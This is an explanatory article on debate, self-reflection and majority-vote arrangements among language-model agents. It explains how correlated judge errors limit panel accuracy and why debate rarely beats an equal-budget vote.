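# Debate and reflection loops in multi-agent AI: when they make a verdict more reliable

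## What are debate and reflection loops, and what are they for?

Debate and reflection loops put the same question to a language model several times to get a more reliable answer. In a debate, two or more models, or copies of the same model, give answers and respond to each other's arguments. In a reflection loop, a model drafts an answer, then revises it in response to criticism. Developers build both into multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on one job. An agent is a language model with a role, a prompt and sometimes tools such as a search engine, and other agents may read what it writes.

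Many such systems perform production tasks, which means they produce work such as code, reports or customer emails. A verdict task ends in a decision that can be right or wrong, such as whether a proof holds or a diagnosis fits. The same loop can improve results on one kind of task and do nothing for the other. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 criticise and rewrite its own output. Its score for dialogue replies, which measured how often evaluators preferred them, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its score on maths problems only went from 92.9% to 93.1%.

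### One question, five arrangements

Suppose a publisher wants to check the claim that a drug reduced deaths against a short summary of the trial. In the trial, hospital admissions fell clearly, but deaths fell by too little to rule out chance. The right verdict is "not supported", which is easy to miss because the number of deaths did go down.

The cheapest arrangement is a single call. One agent gets the summary and the claim, answers "supported" or "not supported", and that answer stands.

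In an independent vote, several agents get the same prompt and none sees what the others wrote. For example, three agents might each get the summary and the claim. Ordinary code then counts their answers and returns the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the version that samples a single model repeatedly. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They expected correct chains to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones, even when their reasoning differed. On a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method suits arithmetic because wrong answers can scatter over many numbers. It helps less with the drug question, because a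 yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out an influential form of peer debate. Each agent first answers separately, as in a vote. Software then copies the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. All the agents revise at the same time, the step can repeat, and a vote can settle any remaining disagreement. In the drug example, one agent may start with "supported" because deaths went down, read two peers who point out that the drop could be chance, and switch. The two careful agents may instead give in to the confident one. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Researchers disagree on whether the exchange improves on a plain vote that uses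 the same amount of compute.

In a judged debate, agents argue and a separate judge alone decides the outcome. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a proposer and a critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The proposer writes an answer, and the critic commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it. Each then gives two speeches. They write at the same time within a round, so neither can reply to the other until the next round. The judge, a weaker model, reads the question, the answer and the speeches, and rules the answer right or wrong.

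Consultancy is the same set-up without the critic. The proposer argues for its own answer, and the judge rules. It is the usual baseline for judged debate because it shows how the judge would have ruled after hearing only one side. In some earlier experiments, the consultant had to defend an answer it would not have given, which made the baseline artificially weak. Elasky and colleagues instead let each participant argue for the position it chose.

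Self-reflection needs only one model. Madaan and colleagues use three prompts, which ask the model to write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments. The model repeats the commenting and rewriting until the result meets a stopping rule, up to four times in their tests. Throughout, it receives no information about the trial that it did not have at the start.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a score to the loop. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a third component writes a short note on what went wrong, and the actor reads it before trying again. The method depends on where the score comes from. For household chores in a text-based game, one evaluator was a simple rule that flagged an agent for repeating itself or taking more than 30 actions. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared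 the answer with the correct one. That comparison isn't available in a real verdict task, because anyone who already had the correct answer wouldn't need a verdict.

A more modest and realistic outside check for the drug example is to require the agent to quote the sentence it based its verdict on, then have a program search the summary for that sentence. This catches invented quotations but not bad inferences from real ones.

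### Counting the calls

Three agents that each answer once and revise twice make nine model calls. In general, *n* agents with *r* rounds of revision make *n*(*r* + 1) calls. Published counts of rounds may include the first answers, however. Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three agents and two rounds, and their worked examples label the first, separate answers "Round 1". If their two rounds include those answers, they take six calls.

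The calls also grow longer. Providers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the trial summary takes 2,000 tokens and each answer takes 300. A first answer then needs a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. If each agent keeps the whole exchange in view, its first revision adds three answers to the prompt (its own and two from its peers), which makes 2,900 tokens, and its second revision adds three more, which makes 3,800. Over all nine calls the prompts come to 26,100 tokens. Nine independent votes would need 18,000, so the debate uses 45% more input for the same number of calls. With *D* for the length of the document and *A* for the length of an answer, the total is

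*n*(*r* + 1)*D* + *n*²*A* · *r*(*r* + 1)/2

and the second term, which a vote does not have, grows with the square of the number of agents.

Du and colleagues limited this for larger groups by having a model summarise the other agents' answers before passing them on, which took an extra call. They also noticed that in long debates the models of the time attended mostly to the latest messages. Debate also takes longer than voting, because each round has to wait for the one before, while nine votes can run at once.

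### Pooling a judgement and externalising it

The five arrangements use two methods to reduce error. Pooling uses a rule to combine several agents' judgements on the same question, which helps when the agents make different mistakes. Externalising gives the decision to someone or something that did not produce the answer, which helps when the producer cannot detect its own mistake. Peer debate pools but does not externalise, because every agent that votes has also written one of the answers. A panel of outside judges would do both.

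| Arrangement | Model calls | Pools judgements | Externalises the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | no | no |
| Independent vote, three agents | 3 | yes | no |
| Peer debate, three agents, two revisions | 9 | yes | no |
| Consultancy, two speeches | 4 | no | yes |
| Judged debate, two rounds of speeches | 7 | no | yes |
| Self-reflection, two revisions | 5 | no | no |
| Reflection with an outside check, two revisions | 5, plus the checks | no | as far as the check reaches |

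The seven calls in a judged debate produce the answer, the critic's initial stance, four speeches and the ruling. Self-reflection takes five calls because each revision needs one for comments and another for the rewrite.

### What to measure

The obvious measure, accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right), can mislead. If 80 out of 100 claims are supported by their documents, a judge that always answers "supported" scores 80% but misses all 20 unsupported claims.

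Two further measures, false acceptance and false rejection, reveal that judge's flaw. False acceptance means approving something wrong, here an unsupported claim, and the lazy judge does this for all 20 unsupported claims. False rejection means turning down something right, which the lazy judge never does. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, a score they calculate separately for right and wrong answers and then average, so that a judge cannot do well by always giving the same ruling.

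False acceptances and false rejections are seldom equally harmful. Elasky and colleagues consider judges whose rulings are used as rewards to train another model. In that setting, a false acceptance reinforces flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a reward the model had earned. A hospital screening for a treatable disease might well consider false rejections worse.

Wrong unanimity is the share of questions on which all the agents agree on an incorrect answer. It is worth measuring separately because people tend to look more closely when agents disagree, so they are less likely to catch an error the agents share. Du and colleagues saw debates in which the agents converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

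These methods use model calls, tokens and time. A fair test is therefore an equal-budget comparison, in which both sides get the same number of calls or tokens. A debate that uses nine calls may do better than a single call but worse than a vote over nine calls.

### Two methods with one name

Debate came into this field as a proposed way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly, which is not its main purpose in multi-agent software. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal relies on a hypothesis, which the paper presents as something to test, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

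Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every consideration about either place, because each debater picks the point most likely to defeat the other. Irving and colleagues showed that in an idealised version, with perfect debaters and a fast algorithm for a judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe that this class is far larger than NP, the class of problems for which such a judge could check a single agent's answer. They stressed that this was an analogy, and that whether debate works with human judges is an empirical question. After training, the agents can skip the debate and just give their opening answers.

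Five years later, Du and colleagues aimed to get better answers from models already in use, with no judge and no training, and they noted the difference from the 2018 proposal. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, calls the two debate for oversight and debate for answer generation. Evidence about one does not carry over easily to the other. A judged debate can succeed without either debater changing its position, as long as the judge learns something, but peer debate can improve on the first vote only if at least one model revises its answer.

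Some designs mix the two. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) assigns one agent to the affirmative side and tells another to disagree with it. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If the rounds run out first, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. The format resembles judged debate, but the purpose is a better answer, as with Du and colleagues. Liang and colleagues devised it because they had found that once a model reflecting alone has settled on an answer, it tends to stick to it, even if it is wrong.

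### What the design guides describe

Cloud companies and AI developers now publish guides to these arrangements, mostly for production tasks. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system*, last reviewed in May 2026, describes a review-and-critique pattern in which a generator produces work, such as code, and a critic tests it against fixed criteria, then approves it, rejects it or returns it with comments. This takes at least one extra model call, and each round of revision adds delay and cost. In the guide's iterative refinement pattern, one or more agents rework a stored draft until it reaches a quality threshold or the loop hits its maximum number of passes. The pattern closest to peer debate is the "swarm", in which every agent can message every other. Google Cloud calls it the most complex and costly multi-agent pattern to build.

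Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* describes a similar "maker-checker" loop as one form of group chat, in which all agents write to one shared thread. It suggests limiting group chats to three agents or fewer because larger ones are hard to control. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends a generator and a verifier when avoiding a wrong output is worth another cycle. It warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it gets. An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), tells developers to try a single call first and add a loop only if they can measure the improvement.

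The stopping rules in these guides can be unreliable when the product is a verdict. In *Debate-based Cooperation*, from the pattern catalogue of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, a debate ends after a set number of rounds or when the agents reach consensus, so agents who all agree on a wrong answer also meet the stopping rule. A loop that runs until a critic approves gives wrong answers several chances to get through. If the critic passes one wrong draft in ten, its errors are independent, and the generator submits up to four drafts, all of them wrong, the chance that a wrong draft gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

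## Why would several judges be more reliable than one?

Several judges can be more reliable than one because a majority vote cancels out mistakes that only a few of them make. A judge here is any model that gives a verdict, and a panel or jury is a group of judges that vote. The benefit depends on how accurate the judges are and how often they make the same mistakes. Language models very often make the same mistakes. In studies from 2026, panels of 9 to 32 models provided about as much evidence as two or three independent voters.

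### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem is about a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and each decides independently. Under those conditions, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

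Take five judges who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are. There are ten ways to pick which three are right, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 36.0%, and the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. Together that makes 83.7%. For an odd number of judges *n*, each right with probability *p*, the general formula is

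P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* above *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The top row shows the theorem's reverse case, where each judge is right less than half the time. Voting then makes the verdict less reliable, and adding judges makes it less reliable still. This could easily happen with the drug trial. If most models take the lower number of deaths as proof that the drug worked, a bigger panel will be more likely to approve the false claim.

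A model can have a good average and still usually get some questions wrong. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 70%, but a vote over five samples gets only 74.6% right instead of 83.7%, and adding more samples can't raise that above 75%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general result that, as the samples from one model increase, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

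### Counting effective votes

In that example the errors are no longer independent. If one sample is wrong, the question is probably one of the hard ones, and the other samples are probably wrong too.

To measure this, write down a 1 for each question a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right. The correlation between two judges' lists is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. Averaging over all pairs of judges gives ρ, and the number of effective votes is

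n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging *n* independent votes divides their variance by *n*. If the votes have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large, which makes the panel's average as noisy as the average of n_eff independent votes. In the example with easy and hard questions, ρ is 0.57, so five samples are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes.

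Adding judges cannot raise n_eff, the effective number of independent judges, above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent members.

Effective votes measure how steady a panel's vote is, which can differ from how accurate it is. *Odds Law* separates two cases. If the judges' shared influences never push their chance of being right below 50% on any question, a large enough panel still finds the truth, though accuracy rises more slowly as judges are added. If some questions mislead most of the panel, adding judges doesn't correct the verdict on those questions. Two panels with the same ρ can therefore have different maximum accuracies.

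### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives

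9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 effective votes

The raw counts show the same thing. All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been right on about 29 pairs and all wrong on practically none. With three possible labels, the judges could be wrong in different ways, but on 29 of those 51 pairs they all chose the same wrong label. The panel was therefore unanimous and wrong on 2.9% of all pairs, or about one in eleven of the pairs on which it was unanimous.

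The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. The simulation accounted for each pair's difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators had disagreed, but difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy gained only 0.2 percentage points.

Part of the correlation is probably due to many of these pairs being ambiguous, so that a judge that disagrees with the human majority is not always wrong. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

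Larger panels do no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a panel of 32 models on the same family of datasets and found that it was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

### Juries of small models and repeated samples

Kohli's task depends on fine distinctions of meaning, so it may be unusually hard for panels. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested a more clear-cut task, in which 16 small models received a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of 64,824 solutions. Among all ten possible three-judge juries from the top five models, the best was right on 89.61% and the worst on 88.82%. The best jury's 0.06-point lead over Phi-4 is half the standard error, and the jury needed three times as many calls.

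Laddha and colleagues also let three judges debate, with up to five rounds of criticism and revision. The best debate used three copies of Qwen3-4B and scored 87.04%, while one copy alone scored 87.81%. The best debate between different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. They think a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives the debaters little to examine, so a confident error can spread to judges that had been right. Discussion can therefore remove any independence the judges had at the start.

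Repeated samples from one model are the least independent of all. In a July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang sampled single judges several times on 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the correlation between samples was 0.944 to 0.972, so five samples were worth barely more than one independent vote. For MiniMax's models, it was 0.664 to 0.706, so five were worth about 1.3 or 1.4. With the smallest Qwen3 model, one sample was right 46.3% of the time, and a vote over five was right 48.2% of the time.

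Yang and colleagues also predicted how accurate these juries would be. Predictions that assumed the judges were independent were off by a median of 7.8 points. When they included the measured correlation, the median error fell to 0.8 points. Juries of different models were also less accurate than predicted under independence.

Different models usually share fewer errors than repeated samples of one model do, but sometimes only slightly fewer. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on the same shares, and the correlation between their errors was 0.96. Together, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, against 64.9% for independent voters of the same ability.

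### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on overlapping text, and some use one model's output to train another, so different judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found shared errors even between ordinary language models and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. On 84 of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The Decider's published training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of its examples, and a related model was one of the three language models in the comparison.

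Better models can still make similar mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier research on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

The prompt can also mislead every judge at once. If the summary of the drug trial leaves out how uncertain the death figures are, no judge can take that uncertainty into account. Missing information may also have misled the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. On most of their datasets, the judges read rubrics that the two researchers had written, while the human raters had followed each dataset's own instructions, which may have contained conventions that the rubrics left out. They list this and shared training as possible causes, but can't separate the two with their data. Wording alone seems to matter little. When Kohli rephrased the prompt or reversed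 the order of the labels, the number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Models from one family also share preferences. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers written by models from the same four families. The 9,312 judgements covered 194 prompts, six pairings, two orders of presentation and four judges. The study held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because a judge might favour its own family only because that family's answers are better. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge of that family than from the other three.

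Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, giving each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues included predictability in their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This does not prove familiarity causes the preference, since good answers may also be easier to predict.

### When a weaker judge is worth adding

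Suppose a panel has two judges, A and B, who are each right 80% of the time and err independently. They are both right on 64% of questions, both wrong on 4%, and split on 32%. A third judge can change the outcome only when they split. If the third judge is a copy of A, the panel always agrees with A and is right 80% of the time. If it is an independent judge who is right only 65% of the time, the panel is right 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.32, or 84.8%, of the time. The weaker judge helps more because it is right on most of the questions that split the other two. A judge that was usually wrong on those questions would bring the panel below 80%, however much it differed from A and B.

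Li and colleagues found that this trade improved accuracy in some real panels. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and allowed at most two substitutions. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Panel accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The gain is small, and finding the right substitutes required questions with known answers. Similarly, Kohli found that removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the nine-judge panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

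The number of effective votes does not always reflect the value of a different kind of judge. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models rule on whether pieces of code worked, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a few tests. The number of effective votes hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 11.2 points on the 16.2% of cases that the panel had decided by four votes to three. Accuracy could not change on the other cases, because one vote cannot overturn a margin of three or more. This limits how much one good judge can help a panel, since 370 of the panel's 569 errors were in those other cases.

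Mixing model families is the most practical way to get different judges, but the evidence on it is uneven. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, when seven model families checked product descriptions for Amazon. With three votes, three families using one prompt were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family using three prompts.

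Giving judges different material can help even when they all run on the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers used one model to identify speakers in recordings of council meetings, but each received different examples or context. Individually they were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been about 94% accurate.

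### The case for panels

Even two or three effective votes can still help. Three independent judges who are each right 88% of the time would reach 96% by majority vote. Scarinci and colleagues came close to this with 21 judges, made by combining seven models with three prompts. The judges' average accuracy was 88.0%. The correlation among them was 0.36, so the panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet its majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

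The comparison favours the panel somewhat. For 89% of the products, the reference answer was a label that Scarinci and colleagues had accepted because the panel's majority agreed with it. A single judge that was right where the majority was wrong would have been marked wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and found that 3% were wrong, so the panel's true lead may be smaller than three points.

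A panel's advantage also depends on which judge it is compared with. Kohli's panel only tied with the best judge on the first dataset, and it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best judge on two others. But finding the best judge requires a set of questions with known answers. Picking one of the nine judges at random for the first dataset would have given 67.5% accuracy on average, 4.5 points less than the panel. A panel makes more sense when there is no good way to test the judges first.

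Panels can also dilute one judge's bias, provided the other members don't share it. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel, with one judge from each of the four families, with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the candidates. Changing the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes. All four judges had some preference for whichever answer came first, which a balanced panel could not fix. Swapping the order reversed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, so presenting each pair in both orders is better than adding judges.

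Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, studied what a second opinion adds when one judge may be poor. They preregistered their hypotheses but later dropped one of six planned judges. The remaining five, from three companies, re-judged 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The ranking of the nine competing systems depended heavily on the judge, with correlations to the human ranking from 0.17 to 0.89. A majority vote of all five judges had a correlation of 0.78, lower than the best single judge.

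Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the human voters on 22 of 23 comparisons between systems, and both were wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other added nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 comparisons and was right on only seven. Requiring either of the other two to agree with it removed six of its seven errors, but left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion. The second judge helped because GPT-6 Luna was often wrong, and someone without the human votes could not have known whether they had a judge like that or two accurate ones.

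## Does debate among agents beat a vote over independent answers?

Peer debate usually beats a single answer. But when a vote over independent answers gets the same number of model calls, debate mostly ties or loses, and it takes more compute because the agents have to read one another's answers. The clearest exception comes from a study in which a strong model judged other models' answers, but debate there used far more calls than the vote.

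### What the first results left open

Du and colleagues reported that debate beat a single agent on all six of their benchmarks, whether that agent reasoned step by step or reflected on its own answer. But the debating agents could read each other's work, and the system also had several answers to choose from. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 78.4% of the time. A debate that also reached 78.4% would therefore appear to be an 8.4-point improvement over a single judge, even if the discussion had no effect.

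Researchers can separate the two effects by counting a vote on the agents' first answers, before any agent has read another's. Earlier debate papers, including Du and colleagues', also reported gains over voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, suspect that part of this gain came from the software that extracts each agent's final answer. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues made the agents put their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. A single agent's score rose from 66.2% to 87.1%, so about a fifth of its answers had apparently been marked wrong only because the software misread them. Du and colleagues used other models, so this doesn't prove that misread answers produced their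 gains.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues tested five copies of one model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, GSM8K, medical exam questions, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and pairs of replies from which the model had to pick the more helpful and harmless one. They tried three debate layouts. In the first, every agent reads all the others; in the second, each agent reads only some of the others; in the third, a central agent collects the answers and writes the updated one. The vote counts the five initial answers.

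| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each reads some others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote won with only five calls, while the debate in which all agents read one another's answers used 15. Longer debates did worse. With Qwen, the score for that same debate setup fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

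The results vary by benchmark, however. Qwen's vote was right on 99.0% of the arithmetic questions, compared with 76.0% for two rounds of debate, and it also won clearly on GSM8K. Voting does well on these two benchmarks because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. On the other five, Qwen averaged 70.3% with debate and 69.1% with voting, while Llama averaged 64.7% with debate and 66.1% with voting. Each benchmark has only 100 to 300 questions, so gaps of a point or two mean little. On the pairs of replies, the task most like a verdict, every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

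The results were similar with stronger models. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and one round of debate scored within a point of each other on each of four benchmarks.

### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They describe an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. Formally, the agent first draws its answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws an answer using them. The 3/5 is an average over the first draw.

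The agent reads the other agents' answers and its own last one, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. This is the standard Bayesian update for an agent that treats each answer as another draw from the same source.

In an example with three identical agents, each starts with weights of 3 and 2 and reads the others' answers. After one exchange, each agent's weights add up to 8, and its belief in the right answer depends on how many of the three first answers were right.

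| Right first answers | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%, which is where they started. The same happens with other numbers. Let *S* be the total weight, *p* the belief in the right answer and *N* the number of answers the agent reads. The weight on the right answer is then *pS*, and on average *Np* of the answers are right, so the expected new belief is

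(*pS* + *Np*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

This sequence is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Individual debates go well or badly, but the average stays the same.

The proof requires each agent to have, on average, the same belief as the agents whose answers it reads. This holds if all the agents are identical and every agent reads every answer. It can fail if the agents differ or if each reads only its neighbours' answers.

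The theorem concerns one agent's belief, but the verdict comes from a vote. In the example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time on the first answers and 64.2% after one exchange. The exchange doesn't make the agents individually more accurate, and because they have all read the same answers, their errors cancel out less in the vote.

### What the theorem leaves out

This model counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, so a careful proof adds the same weight as a lucky guess. Suppose right answers come with better arguments, so each adds 2 to its weight while a wrong answer still adds 1. The expected belief in the example then rises from 60% to 66.3% after one exchange, and the vote is right 72.4% of the time instead of 64.8%. If wrong answers were more persuasive, debate would make the verdict less reliable. The result therefore depends on whether sound arguments persuade models more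 than unsound ones.

Choi and colleagues checked their theory by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. Most of the curves are nearly flat. For instance, Qwen's agents began and ended at about 80% on the medical questions. On formal logic, however, they fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The curves also appear to start after the first exchange, since Qwen's agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic in round one, whereas a single agent working alone scored 81.4%. The first exchange therefore seems to have made agents worse at arithmetic, which would not be expected under a martingale.

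Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, saw movement in the opposite direction in their debates among small models. Agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. This doesn't show that the better arguments won, because following the majority can produce the same pattern. If all three agents in the example adopted the majority's first answer, their average accuracy would rise from 60% to 64.8% without any of them weighing an argument, and the result of the vote would not change.

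A debate beats the first-round vote only if it corrects more majorities than it spoils. Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models 42.9%. But right majorities are usually much more common than wrong ones, so overturning even a small share of the right ones can cancel the gain.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate towards right answers. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average to 82.9% after five rounds, but it requires having the right answer in advance. Two practical versions used the majority's answer instead. In one, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers, and in the other, each agent adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both brought two-round debate up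 to about 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove the opposite, that debate is more accurate than the first vote. In their model, a response is evidence about how to interpret the task, so one good response can lead other agents to the right interpretation. Their proof assumes that at least one agent starts with that interpretation, so it doesn't cover questions that every agent misreads. It also assumes that agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and they acknowledge that copying or shared biases could violate this. Neither theorem can settle the dispute, because each starts from an assumption about whether reasons matter.

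### Tests with equal budgets

Ferreira and colleagues ran debates with 23 open models from eleven developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model each answered a question and revised their answer twice, producing nine answers. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each benchmark had 100 questions.

| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine |
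|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate looks better than a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. Debate and the vote differ by more than chance would explain only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote did better. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but because of the rereading, debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Almost all of debate's benefit came early. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through round five.

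Debate at first seemed to do worse than this, trailing the vote by 1.84 points in a wider set of comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues then found that some models had filled their context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, and had no room left to answer. The scoring software counted the empty replies as wrong. With a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. A vote can't fail this way because its prompts don't grow.

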